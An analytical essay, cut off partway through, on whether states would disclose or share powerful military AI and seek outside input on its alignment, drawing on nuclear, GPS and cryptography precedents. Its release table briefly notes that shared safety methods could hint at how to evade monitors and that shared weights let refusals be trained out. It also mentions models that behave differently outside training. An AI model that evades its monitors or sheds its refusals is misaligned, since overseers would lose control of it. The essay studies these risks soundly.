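# Whether governments would share powerful military AI with the world and seek outside input on its alignment

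## What could be shared, and who could be asked

Armed forces and security services, like the public, now use large AI models that write, program, analyse documents and carry out tasks on a computer. States have often kept their strongest military technology secret and released some of it later, as the United States did with satellite navigation. It is unclear whether they would do the same with a very powerful AI system, or whether they would let anyone outside a small group of cleared officials influence how it behaves.

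Suppose a defence ministry has an AI system more powerful than any available to the public. The system finds flaws in foreign networks, drafts campaign plans and speeds up weapons research. The ministry must decide what to tell outsiders, what to give them and what to ask them, and it may decide differently for its own parliament, its allies, its rivals and everyone else.

Disclosure means telling outsiders that a system exists, what it can do or how it should behave. On August 31, 2026, the Pentagon announced that its staff could use ChatGPT Mil, a version of OpenAI's chatbot that officials described as "tailored to warfighter needs", as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*. The announcement did not give the public access to it. Sharing means giving outsiders use of a system, its inner workings, its safety methods or the gains from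 it. In *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), OpenAI listed "trusted access" partnerships for cyber defence with Australia, Japan, Germany and several other allied states. Consultation means asking people outside the project for their views before deciding, and answering what they say. OpenAI has done a version of this with the Model Spec, its public rulebook for its models. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company has made many changes after feedback forms, published criticism and efforts to gather "democratic inputs".

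A state can do any one of these without the others. It could secretly lend a system to an ally, announce a system but refuse all access to it, or ask its citizens about rules for military AI in general without admitting that it has any.

### Where a military system comes from

The examples of sharing and consultation come from a company because companies rather than ministries build the strongest models. Money explains much of this. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, puts the US defence department's 2025 spending on research, development and testing at about $140 billion. Private American investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. Pruet and colleagues think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research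 budget of nearly every country. The comparison is rough because company accounts rarely separate the cost of developing AI from the cost of running it as a business.

The Pentagon therefore buys commercial models and adapts them. Its GenAI.mil platform, unveiled in December 2025 for more than 3 million service members, civilian employees and contractors, began with Google's Gemini and added ChatGPT and Grok the following August. All three are approved for sensitive but unclassified data. Commercial models also run on classified networks, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). The planned move followed a dispute over contract limits. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the military versions are more capable than the models anyone can buy. One official told Vincent that work that took four hours on government systems took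 twenty minutes at home with Claude, Anthropic's public model. GenAI.mil did not allow the official to build agents.

A government may nevertheless be able to use a model stronger than any public one for some weeks without owning it. President Trump's executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), told agencies to design a voluntary scheme under which developers let the government use their most cyber-capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence service, uses a classified test to help decide which models qualify. Outsiders do not know how often the government gets this early access. When *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) described the agency's key role in the scheme, the NSA's deputy director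 had not said which companies were taking part.

Training could create a more lasting gap. The Decoder, drawing on MIT Technology Review, described Pentagon discussions about letting companies train military versions of their models on classified data. A copy of the model would go into an accredited data centre and learn from material such as surveillance reports and battlefield assessments. Until then, models could read secret documents but not learn from them. A ministry can remove the secret files a model has read before lending it out, but a model that has learned from them may repeat parts of them to anyone who asks the right question.

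"Military-origin" therefore has to cover any AI system that armed forces or security services build or commission, that a state takes over before general release, or that is specially adapted for classified use. In late 2026 the known cases are mostly adaptations of commercial models. Later ones could include a model that a government seizes or buys outright before its public release, or the product of a single state-run project modelled on the Manhattan Project, as some Americans have urged.

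### Classification

*Executive Order 13526*, which President Obama issued in 2009, sets the American rules for classifying information. An official may classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had it produced, if it fits a listed category such as weapons systems or the capabilities of systems that bear on national security, and if the official can describe the damage its release would do. Information is marked "Confidential" if release would cause damage, "Secret" if the damage would be serious and "Top Secret" if it would be exceptionally grave. To see it, a person needs a favourable security decision from an agency, a signed nondisclosure agreement and a "need to know". Agencies may even refuse to confirm that a record exists. Officials may not classify something to hide lawbreaking or spare an agency embarrassment, and they must set an end date, normally within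 ten years and at most 25, with a few exceptions. A company's ordinary model falls outside these rules because the government neither owns nor controls it, but a version trained for the Pentagon on secret data could well fall under them.

### What a state could release

A ministry can share some of its work on military AI without handing over everything. The table lists what it could share, roughly from least to most dangerous to give away.

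| What the state releases | What a rival would gain | What an outside reviewer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Existence: the fact that there is such a system | Evidence that it is possible, and a reason to hurry or to spy | Start asking questions; a legislator could call a hearing |
| Capabilities: what it can do, and how well | A list of things to defend against, and of gaps to exploit | Judge which uses need limits, and how strict |
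| Behaviour specification: a written account of how a model should act, whom it should obey and what it should refuse | Knowledge of when the system will hold back, which an enemy could try to trigger | Dispute the rules, and compare the model's conduct with them |
| Safety case: a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use | A guide to its known weaknesses and to the tests nobody ran | Check whether the evidence supports the conclusion |
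| Safety methods: ways of training, testing and monitoring a model | A more dependable system of its own, and hints for evading monitors | Try the methods on other models and look for failures |
| Supervised use: outsiders send requests to a system that its owner runs and watches | The system's answers until the owner cuts it off, perhaps enough of them to train an imitation | Test the behaviour directly |
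| Model weights: the numbers that a model learns in training | The system itself, to run and alter at will | Study its internals, retrain it and look for the worst it can do |

The order is open to argument, beginning with the first row. Announcing a system may be riskier than it looks, because a rival's reaction depends on what the rival thinks the system will do. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI brings gradual gains, a state that has fallen behind has little reason to attack, since it can tolerate the result. They say the weaker state has a stronger motive to strike early if a small lead would soon become decisive. On this reasoning, disclosure calms a rival who learns that the lead is modest but may alarm one who learns that it is large. Pruet and colleagues call the question of when to reveal hidden capabilities "a difficult one" and do not answer it.

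Of the items in the table, behaviour specifications look like the ones governments could share with the most benefit for the least risk. Most of what one contains is of little use to an enemy, and a ministry could withhold the few passages that are. Outsiders can also examine one without any access to the developer, as Mor, Abend and colleagues did in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* after Anthropic published the 84-page constitution that it uses to shape Claude's values. But the published documents may not describe the models that matter most here. Anthropic wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026) for its "mainline, general-access" models, and acknowledged in it that some of its specialised models do not fully fit. Behaviour specifications also settle how often a model should refuse, yet the public needed a lawsuit to learn what the Pentagon initially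 wanted from OpenAI on this point. The Intercept sued under the Freedom of Information Act, the American law on access to government records, and Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported that the military had sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

Safety cases are harder to release, because an honest one records what went wrong in testing. A ministry could publish the argument and show the evidence only to cleared readers, but other readers would then have to take the most important part on trust. Companies offer something looser, a description of a procedure rather than a finished argument about one particular system. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, sets out how the company assesses and reduces catastrophic risks from models it has released, and in some cases from models it uses only internally.

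Safety methods may belong higher up the table. If a rival lost control of its AI, the harm could spread well beyond its borders, so a government may benefit from teaching the rival how to prevent this. But a method that makes a model follow orders reliably works just as well for a hostile commander. Governments do not treat all safety work as open. In August, *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported that the White House and AI companies were working on secret safety measures.

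The most important difference in the table is between its last two rows. An owner can end supervised use the same day, but nobody can recall weights once they have been shared. Anyone with a copy can train the refusals out of it, so the behaviour specification can't be enforced on that copy.

### Questions for experts and questions for the public

Alignment here means both making an AI system pursue the goals and respect the limits its makers intend, and choosing those goals and limits. A behaviour specification involves both. OpenAI's Model Spec has a "chain of command" that ranks instructions from OpenAI, from developers who build on its models and from users. It also has hard rules that neither developers nor users can override, and defaults that they can. Deciding who should be at the top of the ranking is not a technical question, but whether a model obeys the ranking is. OpenAI concedes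 that training can go wrong in ways that are hard to see, because a model may give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in a new situation.

Even a very clever model would not necessarily work out the right conduct for itself. As OpenAI points out, intelligence can often replace detailed rules in mathematics, where there is an agreed test of success, but it "does not tell you what tradeoffs to make" between values.

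Suppose a military model helps to plan strikes and must refuse clearly unlawful orders. Engineers try two wordings of the rule. Under the first, the model carries out ten unlawful orders in every thousand and wrongly refuses five lawful ones. Under the second, it carries out two and wrongly refuses fifty. Experts can measure and explain those rates, and perhaps find a wording that improves on both. But they have no special authority on how many lawful strikes it is worth delaying to prevent one unlawful strike, so an expert panel's approval of the specification doesn't show that the public accepts it. Citizens, the soldiers who would wait for the strike and the people who live near the target can all have a view on that tradeoff. They can't tell from the text whether the training worked, however, so a specification they support may still fail in use.

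Even if elected ministers and the laws of war have already chosen the values, ministries still have reason to consult outsiders, because the law leaves open a great deal that a specification has to settle: when a model should warn, when it should stop and ask, and how much it should infer from a vague order. OpenAI comes close to treating the matter as settled when it writes that many of the most consequential questions about AI in national security belong to "the democratic process", with companies there to inform it. That is a sound reason for companies not to decide alone, but it doesn't justify ministries consulting nobody. The gap left by the law is also growing. By October 2026, when OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* appeared, the company had reorganised its guidance around five values so that models could use judgement where their instructions run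 out.

### Who could be asked

Cleared experts could in principle see everything in the table, including the weights, and they are the obvious people to ask about the technical questions. But they lack independence, because the agency decides who has a need to know and the experts sign away the right to say what they found. Special access programmes are a tighter form of secrecy for a small number of people. In these programmes, an agency head may limit access even for the Information Security Oversight Office, which supervises the classification system, to that office's director.

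Unlike experts, legislators can refuse funding and change the law, but they are short of time and staff. In a post on democratic oversight, OpenAI argues that review becomes nearly impossible when small teams with "paper-era methods" face systems that work at machine speed. The mismatch is real enough, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in pointing it out because it sells the kind of tool that might help.

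Unlike cleared experts, independent researchers may publish what they like but see very little. They can still criticise a released specification and test the commercial model that a military version is based on, though adapting it for military use may have changed the behaviour they measure. Government testing bodies fall between these two groups. OpenAI was among the first companies to sign voluntary agreements with the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the British AI Security Institute.

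A country's citizens pay for the system, and it may be used against them. They are also the easiest large group to consult without revealing secrets, since asking them about wrongful refusals, as in the question above, discloses nothing about what a ministry has.

American rules allow agencies to pass classified information to foreign governments, including allies, under set conditions. Allies will have questions that no citizen would think to ask, such as whether the system treats allied troops as its own side and whose orders take priority in a joint operation. No ministry would let a rival state help write the rules for its AI, and a rival might lie when asked for its views. Yet both sides may want a few of the same limits, such as that no AI system can launch a nuclear weapon, and they can only find this out by talking to each other.

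That leaves the world's public, most of whom cannot vote in the state that owns the system and live in countries that have no treaty with it. A government could put its questions to a sample of them, but they would have little way to check whether it had listened unless it published the resulting specification.

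## From 1945: offers to share nuclear control, safety devices and missile defence

From August 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. It offered, at least on paper, to give up that lead, which is rare for a government in such a position, but the offer failed. It later had more success with smaller offers, such as research reactors and advice on locking warheads, but Ronald Reagan's promise to share missile defences also failed.

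### Disclosure before and after Hiroshima

Physicists, not generals, started the secrecy around nuclear research. In 1940 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré in New York, began holding back papers that might help Nazi Germany, and colleagues did the same. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) describes one such paper, which reported that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. Withholding it may have mattered a good deal, because German scientists measured graphite incorrectly, settled on heavy water instead and never had enough of it.

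Niels Bohr, the Danish physicist, thought secrecy would be ruinous after the war. He met Winston Churchill in May 1944 and Franklin Roosevelt that August, and urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb project and open talks on controlling it. He argued partly that an offer could look like a sign of trust if it came before the bomb existed, but like a threat if it came later. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), his July 1944 memorandum called for a complete exchange of information and some guarantee of common security, but left out how anyone would verify the arrangement or dispose of the weapons. Churchill and Roosevelt turned him down in September and agreed to have him watched. That month, two of Roosevelt's science chiefs, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, advised that other countries could catch up within four years. They wanted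 to share the science with everyone and keep only the manufacturing and military details secret.

At Potsdam in July 1945, Harry Truman told Stalin only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Soviet spies had been reporting on the bomb project for years, so the remark gave Stalin almost no new information and earned no trust.

The public learned far more a few weeks later, when the War Department released an official account by the physicist Henry DeWolf Smyth on August 12, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. The account, soon known as the Smyth Report, explained the physics and the main ways of producing bomb material, but left out the bomb's design and most of the chemistry and metallurgy. Smyth hoped that informed citizens would take responsibility for policy. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, also wanted to show thousands of scientists what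 they could now disclose, and his foreword threatened penalties for anyone who disclosed more.

Both men got some of what they wanted. Scientists organised, lobbied Congress and helped defeat a military-backed bill for controlling atomic energy at home. Nobody had asked the public about building or using the bomb, but disclosure let people argue about what came next. The Soviet Union printed many copies of a translation for its own scientists and engineers, who could learn from the report which routes had worked and were therefore worth funding.

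### The plan to give up the monopoly

In January 1946 the United Nations set up an Atomic Energy Commission to propose controls. The State Department needed an American position, so a committee under Dean Acheson turned to five consultants: the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, three men from industry, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. Their plan, published in March, is available from Atomic Archive as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*.

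A reactor that produces power also produces plutonium, which can be used in a bomb. The consultants concluded that if governments owned reactors and only promised to use them peacefully, no system of inspection could reliably detect a switch to making weapons. They proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own every dangerous activity, from uranium mining onward. Inspection would then be much easier, because anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules just by opening it, which the consultants called a "red light". The Authority would also do its own research, because if it only policed others, it would soon know too little to recognise a new danger.

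The consultants then worked out what the United States would have to reveal, and when. Their chapter on the transition, also on Atomic Archive, divides the American monopoly into knowledge and physical facilities. The UN talks would require only some theory, mostly about peaceful uses. The Authority would need practical knowledge as it took over each kind of work, but could wait years for anything about weapons. To judge how sensitive these disclosures would be, the consultants used a review from December 1945, in which seven leading scientists had sorted the project's secrets into those to release at once, those to release eventually and those to keep unless there was effective international control. The information needed for the first talks was already public, in the first group, or in about a third of the second. The United States would therefore begin by revealing things that its own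 experts thought it should release anyway. The consultants admitted that this might still save a country acting in bad faith a year or so in building a bomb, or no time at all.

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the plan. The consultants had relied more on openness and early warning than on punishment, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory, but Baruch made punishment central. In his speech of June 14, 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to escape it. He thought that a country that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within twelve months, which left too little time for debate. He also let private companies keep a larger role in mining and refining. Delegates applauded the speech, but Time reported that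 many privately called the veto clause "unrealistic".

### Who had to move first

The American plan worked in stages, and the order mattered as much as the destination.

| Stage | What the Soviet Union gives up | What the United States gives up | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talks at the UN | Nothing yet | Some theory, mostly about peaceful uses | Other delegations, if they know enough to notice a gap |
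| Treaty in force | Its veto over punishment for atomic violations | The same veto, though most UN members were friendly to it | The Security Council, by majority |
| Survey and control of uranium and thorium | The location of its ore, and access to its territory | Information about its own ore, while its bombs and plants stay in its hands | The Authority's staff |
| Later stages | Its plants and any weapons programme | Its plants, its bombs and its weapons know-how | The Authority, by then with laboratories of its own |

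If the arrangement broke down during the uranium survey, the Soviet Union would already have opened its territory and shown outsiders where its ore was, while the United States would still have its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", since Washington could walk away in the early stages with little to lose. They trace it to Baruch's insistence on the survey, but the consultants had already made control of raw materials the Authority's first job, for the sound technical reason that nobody can spot a secret mine without knowing where the ore is. The consultants also reassured American readers that the country would be in "a favorable position" if the plan collapsed at any point, an advantage Moscow had reason to fear.

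Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, reversed the sequence by proposing a ban on atomic weapons, with every existing bomb destroyed within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own law, so the United States would have disarmed first and then depended on Soviet courts to punish Soviet violations. The Security Council veto would stay.

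The two sides did move closer on inspection. In October a Soviet scientific adviser warned that his delegation appeared to oppose all verification. Vyacheslav Molotov, the foreign minister, then proposed permanent international control with special inspection bodies, and Stalin approved the proposal on November 9, according to cables described in the historian David Holloway's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* (Wilson Center). By the end of the year Gromyko had accepted that inspectors could take some decisions by majority. The UN commission adopted the American plan on December 30 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946), in *1946: Creating the Postwar World*, reported that the veto over punishments was the only major disagreement left. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could block it, and it failed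 within months.

Zaidi and Dafoe point out that the veto was probably worth little, because the only real sanction against a great power was the threat of war, so a quarrel over it seems a poor reason to lose such a treaty. The bigger problem was that neither government meant to stop its bomb programme. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. The Americans tested two bombs in the Pacific in July 1946, during the talks, and by then their government was negotiating mainly for propaganda. A fairer sequence of steps would probably not have rescued the plan. But the sequence would have been a serious obstacle even for two sincere governments, because each order required one side to have given up more than the other for a long time.

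The commission was also an early attempt at consultation between states. Its twelve members spent months on the technical and legal questions and produced an 85-page report. Kihss noted that its political recommendations differed only slightly from the resolution Baruch had submitted on December 5. The ten governments that endorsed the American plan had little success in altering it.

### "Born secret"

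While the talks went on, Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, which Truman signed on August 1, 1946. The Act moved the bomb programme from the army to a civilian agency and created a category called "restricted data". This covered all information about making or using atomic weapons, producing nuclear material and using that material for power, unless the agency released it. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because the restriction applies from the moment someone thinks of it. Unlike ordinary classification, the rule required neither an official's decision nor government ownership or control, so it could cover a private citizen's own calculations. In 1979 the government used it to stop *The Progressive*, a magazine, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but dropped the case when a newspaper published similar material.

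The Act shut out Britain too. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and Churchill and Roosevelt had agreed in 1944 to continue full collaboration after the war, but few members of Congress knew of that agreement when they voted. The secrecy did not stop Britain from building its own bomb, which it tested in 1952, but it did make Britain repeat work that the two countries had already done together. American law did not allow close cooperation again until 1958.

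Mark and Scher treat the Act as a precedent for classifying AI research, which would bring companies' ordinary models under the secrecy rules that now exclude them. The main legal obstacle they see is that a court would probably regard such a rule as a "classic prior restraint", a ban on speech before anyone has spoken, and would uphold it only against a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. They think the constitutional protection of speech probably covers a model's algorithms but not its weights. If so, Congress could classify a finished private model more easily than the papers that explain how to train one.

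### Atoms for Peace

By late 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain both had bombs, and secrecy about basic nuclear science gave less protection than before. On December 8 President Eisenhower launched Atoms for Peace at the UN, proposing that the nuclear powers give some of their uranium to an international agency, which would use it for medicine, farming and electricity. Congress loosened the 1946 Act the next year, and the United States began offering other countries research reactors, fuel and training. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957.

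The agency never became the great bank of nuclear fuel that Eisenhower had described, and its main work became inspection. A country that accepts help declares its nuclear material, and inspectors count it and compare it with the records. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, extended this bargain. Members without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under inspection, in return for access to peaceful technology, while five states kept their bombs. The nuclear powers therefore shared some of the benefits of the technology without sharing control of it. They relied on inspectors visiting nationally owned reactors, an arrangement that the consultants of 1946 had expected to fail.

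India used shared nuclear technology to build an explosive device. In the 1950s Canada gave it a research reactor, and the United States supplied the heavy water. India promised to use both for peaceful purposes, but the agreements did not give inspectors the right to check. Indian scientists separated plutonium from the reactor's fuel, and on May 18, 1974 the government exploded a device under the Rajasthan desert. It described the test as a peaceful nuclear explosion. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main nuclear exporting countries formed a group to tighten their export rules.

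India's 1974 test is weaker evidence against inspection than people often assume, because nobody had been allowed to inspect. It is stronger evidence of the risk in sharing knowledge, since American institutions had trained more than a thousand Indian nuclear scientists and engineers by then, and no later rule could undo that. Still, dozens of countries accepted reactors or training, and only a few went on to build bombs. Inspection deserves some of the credit, but alliances, expense and American pressure also held countries back, and their effects are hard to separate.

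### Locks for a rival's bombs

A government may also want to share technology with an enemy if it makes the enemy's weapons less likely to go off by mistake. The best-known example is the permissive action link, a lock inside a nuclear weapon that blocks the arming circuit until someone enters the right code. These locks became urgent after American visitors to European bases in 1960 found nuclear bombs on allied aircraft guarded by a single American sentry. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe. His officials reasoned that an unauthorised Soviet launch would kill as many Americans as an authorised one. In December of that year, a senior Pentagon lawyer therefore described the idea of the locks in a public speech that the officials expected Moscow to read.

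In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding examined when help of this kind succeeds, comparing American dealings with the Soviet Union and later Russia, with China and with Pakistan. His explanation is based on tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that can't be fully written down and that people learn by working with someone who has it. A government can pass on a simple idea in a speech, but sharing a complicated safety system requires engineers from both sides to work together for a long time. They will do that only if they already trust each other enough to talk about sensitive equipment.

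The cases fit this fairly well. The Soviet Union needed only the general idea of the locks in the 1960s, because its engineers could build their own. In the 1990s American and Russian weapons laboratories went much further, working together to guard and account for nuclear material, helped by scientists who had met during joint experiments before the Soviet collapse. China asked for help with locks in the same decade, but the Clinton administration refused because the details might reveal how American warheads worked. Accusations of Chinese spying later ended most contact between American and Chinese laboratories. After 2001 the United States spent about $100 million, largely on equipment and training, to help Pakistan secure its arsenal. It did not hand over its locks, and Pakistani officials worried that any American device might contain a hidden off switch.

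With so few cases, it is hard to separate the effect of trust between engineers from that of the politics that allowed them to meet. Russia in the 1990s was poor, fairly friendly and anxious about its own stockpiles, and Pakistan was less so in each respect. Tacit knowledge better explains why a government willing to share may fail than why it becomes willing.

RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) applies the example to AI, arguing that the United States may again want to make a competitor safer for its own sake but might accidentally improve the competitor's AI. That risk is larger with alignment methods than it was with locks. A lock adds nothing to the force of an explosion, though it can indirectly make a government more willing to keep weapons near a front line. Much alignment work makes the model itself more useful. For example, one widely used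 technique from safety research, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, turned erratic text generators into chatbots that companies could sell.

Engineers can also test a lock by entering the wrong code, but they have no equally simple test of whether a model will behave well in situations its training didn't cover. A country that receives an alignment method may therefore trust its system more than it should. An alignment method also has to work across everything the model might do, while a lock only has to check whether the proper authority has given permission.

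The comparison works better for parts of safety work that an owner can separate from the model. One government can tell another that a certain kind of failure happens and leave it to find its own remedy, much as Washington used the 1962 speech to tell Moscow that a certain kind of lock existed. RAND accordingly suggests avoiding technical cooperation and focusing on incident reports and procedures for managing risk. It also argues, as Ding does, that contact between experts now can make cooperation possible later. Those contacts are fragile. According to NTI (2026), a group that works on reducing nuclear dangers, strategic competition has derailed official cooperation on nuclear security between the United States and China. Experts still met unofficially near Beijing in July 2026, at a centre the two governments had opened together ten years earlier.

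### Reagan's missile defence offer

In March 1983 Reagan announced research into a defence against nuclear missiles, later called the Strategic Defense Initiative. Soviet leaders feared that a country with such a shield could strike first and then stop any surviving missiles launched in return. Reagan responded by offering to share the shield with the Soviet Union. He raised the idea in public in 1984 and in letters to Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, and pressed it at their summit in Reykjavik in October 1986.

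Gorbachev said he could not take the offer seriously. He told Reagan that the United States would not sell his country oil equipment or even dairy machinery, so sharing missile defence would be "a second American revolution". The summit broke up over whether the United States would confine its missile defence tests to the laboratory.

Reagan seems to have meant the offer, so it is a useful test of whether sincerity is enough. It was not, because Gorbachev had to judge what the American government would do after Reagan left office, when the system might exist and a new president and Congress would decide whether to share it. He had plenty of evidence that the government was reluctant to share even much less sensitive goods. Many of Reagan's own advisers doubted that the United States could share the technology safely, because anyone who studies a defence closely also learns how to get past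 it. A more believable offer would have begun with something small and immediate, such as dairy machinery.

Even small steps proved hard when relations between the United States and Russia were less tense. In 2000 the two countries agreed to open a joint centre in Moscow where their officers would share warnings of missile launches, but it never opened.

### How far the comparison reaches

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, the political scientist Rebecca Gibbons (2026) argues that nuclear comparisons are misdirecting AI policy. She examines command, the meaning of safety, and talk of a new Manhattan Project, which the American energy secretary had taken up by 2025. On command, she finds the comparison partly useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model. But a launch kills people directly and within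 minutes, while a released model does its harm later, through the many people who choose to misuse it. Nuclear history has no equivalent of giving the public a powerful tool that anyone can improve.

This objection is stronger for commercial models than for a military system that a state keeps to itself. With a military system, one government's order could again lead directly to harm, so it again matters how many people must agree to the order. Her doubts about equating nuclear safety with AI safety, and about the Manhattan Project label, apply more strongly to a military system. Zaidi and Dafoe give reasons for both doubts. A bomb does not learn or adapt, so its accidents are easier to manage than those of an AI system. Governments funded and controlled early nuclear technology, whereas companies lead in AI and would probably continue their work regardless of what one ministry did.

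The 1946 plan for verification would be hard to apply to AI. It depended on uranium, which comes from a limited number of mines that are difficult to hide from inspectors. A model's weights fit on ordinary storage and can be copied without changing the original. The recent plans for international AI projects therefore need some other "red light" to warn of violations, and large computing centres are the most likely candidate. These plans also face the problem that nobody has identified a point at which more capable AI stops being worth having, whereas a country that can certainly retaliate gains little from more nuclear weapons.

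Governments would still have to settle who moves first, and AI may make that harder. Handing over a model's weights is irreversible in a way that a uranium survey was not. A government that offered only supervised use could cut off access, which Canada could not do with the reactor it had supplied to India before India's 1974 nuclear test. That makes supervised use easier to offer, but less valuable to a government that would depend on it and could lose it in a crisis.

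The expectation that a lead will shrink also applies to AI. The consultants thought the American position would change profoundly within five to twenty years, but the first Soviet test came after little more than three. Whoever runs a secret AI project could likewise overestimate how long they will stay ahead, and an offer to share is worth most while the lead lasts.

LaRoche and Panda argue in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026) that governments should learn to govern AI at home before they aim for international frameworks. The events of 1946 partly support this view. Seven weeks after Baruch offered to share atomic knowledge with an international authority, American law barred officials from sharing it even with Britain. The law could likewise prevent a president from keeping a promise to let allies use a classified AI system, so the allies would be wise to ask what Congress had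 authorised.

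## 1973 to 2017: how satellite navigation and secret cryptography reached the public

After 1973 the United States let the whole world use a military navigation system. It also let outsiders examine ciphers that the NSA had designed or adjusted, though more slowly and with some bad faith. Neither release required a treaty or a rival's consent, which helps explain why both got further than the atomic offers of 1946.

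### Satellite navigation

The Pentagon approved the Global Positioning System (GPS) in December 1973 to guide its ships, aircraft and weapons. Each satellite broadcasts the time and its position. A receiver measures how long the signals took to arrive, converts the delays into distances and calculates its position from them. It needs four satellites because it must solve for three coordinates and the error in its cheap clock.

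The satellites carried two signals from the start. One used a short public code that repeated every thousandth of a second, and anyone could build a receiver for it. The other used a much longer and finer code, which the Pentagon encrypted. Only users with authorised decryption could get the more precise service, as the National Research Council explained in *The Global Positioning System* (1995).

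GPS was designed with an open signal, which test satellites began broadcasting in 1978, though people often date civilian GPS to September 1, 1983, when Soviet forces shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 and killed all 269 people aboard. Two weeks later the White House promised to open GPS to civilian aircraft once it was operational, which it expected in 1988, according to a statement held by the Reagan Library (1983). Nextgov's *How a 1983 Plane Crash Helped Speed Up Civilian Use of GPS* (2014) credits the disaster with hastening civilian use. Reagan added a public commitment, which gave manufacturers and airlines a better reason to invest.

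The commitment covered access to the signal but not its accuracy. The designers had expected civilian receivers to be accurate to about 100 metres, but in tests they were several times more accurate. In 1990 the Air Force therefore began deliberately degrading the civil signal under a policy called Selective Availability. It varied the satellites' clocks slightly in a pattern that only military receivers could remove. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a billionth of a second, so a clock error of 100 billionths of a second made the measured distance to a satellite wrong by 30 metres. The error kept changing, so a civilian could not measure it once and subtract it.

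The deliberate errors soon inconvenienced the armed forces. They had too few military receivers for the Gulf War, so they bought thousands of civilian ones, and the Air Force switched the errors off during the war. At home, the Coast Guard built stations at precisely known locations that measured the current error and broadcast a correction to nearby ships. One part of the government was paying to remove errors that another part had added, and an enemy could have built similar stations.

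President Clinton ended the degradation of civilian GPS signals at midnight on May 1, 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) said civilians would now get positions up to ten times more accurate. Writing for FlightGlobal, Lopez reported that accuracy improved from 100 metres to 10 metres or better. *Data From the First Week Without Selective Availability* reported a horizontal error of 2.8 metres for one receiver in the first few hours, though 10 metres is a fairer guide to what users could rely on. The government also had a commercial motive. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion within three years.

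The United States shared the use of GPS but not control of it. The Air Force still ran the satellites, and Lopez noted that the Pentagon had permission to degrade the signal again in particular regions. Military receivers also kept an encrypted signal that is hard to fake. In 2007 the government made a stronger commitment to civil users by deciding to buy its next generation of satellites without the degrading feature. The official page *Selective Availability* explains that this would make the 2000 decision permanent and remove a source of uncertainty for those users.

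Other powers were still unwilling to depend on an American military service. Russia kept GLONASS, a Soviet system first launched in 1982, and later paid to restore it after years of neglect. China launched its first BeiDou satellites in 2000 and completed a global system in 2020. The European Union built Galileo under civilian control, although most of its members were American allies that already had free access to GPS. In 2001 the American deputy defence secretary, Paul Wolfowitz, wrote to NATO defence ministers to object to Galileo's proposed signals. In 2004 the United States and the EU agreed on a design that would let American forces jam Galileo's open signal in a war zone without jamming their own. Sharing GPS brought the United States an industry and much goodwill, but states that could afford their own system still wanted one.

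### The Data Encryption Standard

Anyone can check a GPS receiver by standing at a known location, but users of a cipher have no similar test, because a weak cipher appears to work as well as a strong one until somebody breaks it. Cryptography is therefore the closest precedent for outside review of an AI system that a secret agency has helped shape.

In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards, a civilian agency now called the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), asked for a cipher to protect unclassified data. It wanted to publish the whole algorithm, so security would depend only on keeping the key secret. According to NIST's *Data Encryption Standard*, few people outside the intelligence agencies knew enough to help. IBM offered a cipher, and the bureau asked the NSA to evaluate it.

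The result, the Data Encryption Standard (DES), scrambles a message 64 bits at a time in sixteen rounds. In each round, eight fixed tables called S-boxes replace groups of six bits with groups of four. Most of the other steps only move bits around or add them together, which ordinary algebra could undo, so the cipher's strength depends heavily on the numbers in the tables.

The bureau published the design for comment in 1975 and held two workshops the next year. At the September workshop, it sought expert opinions on the cipher's mathematics, and Branstad, Gait and Katzke wrote the report. The critics had two main worries but could check only one of them.

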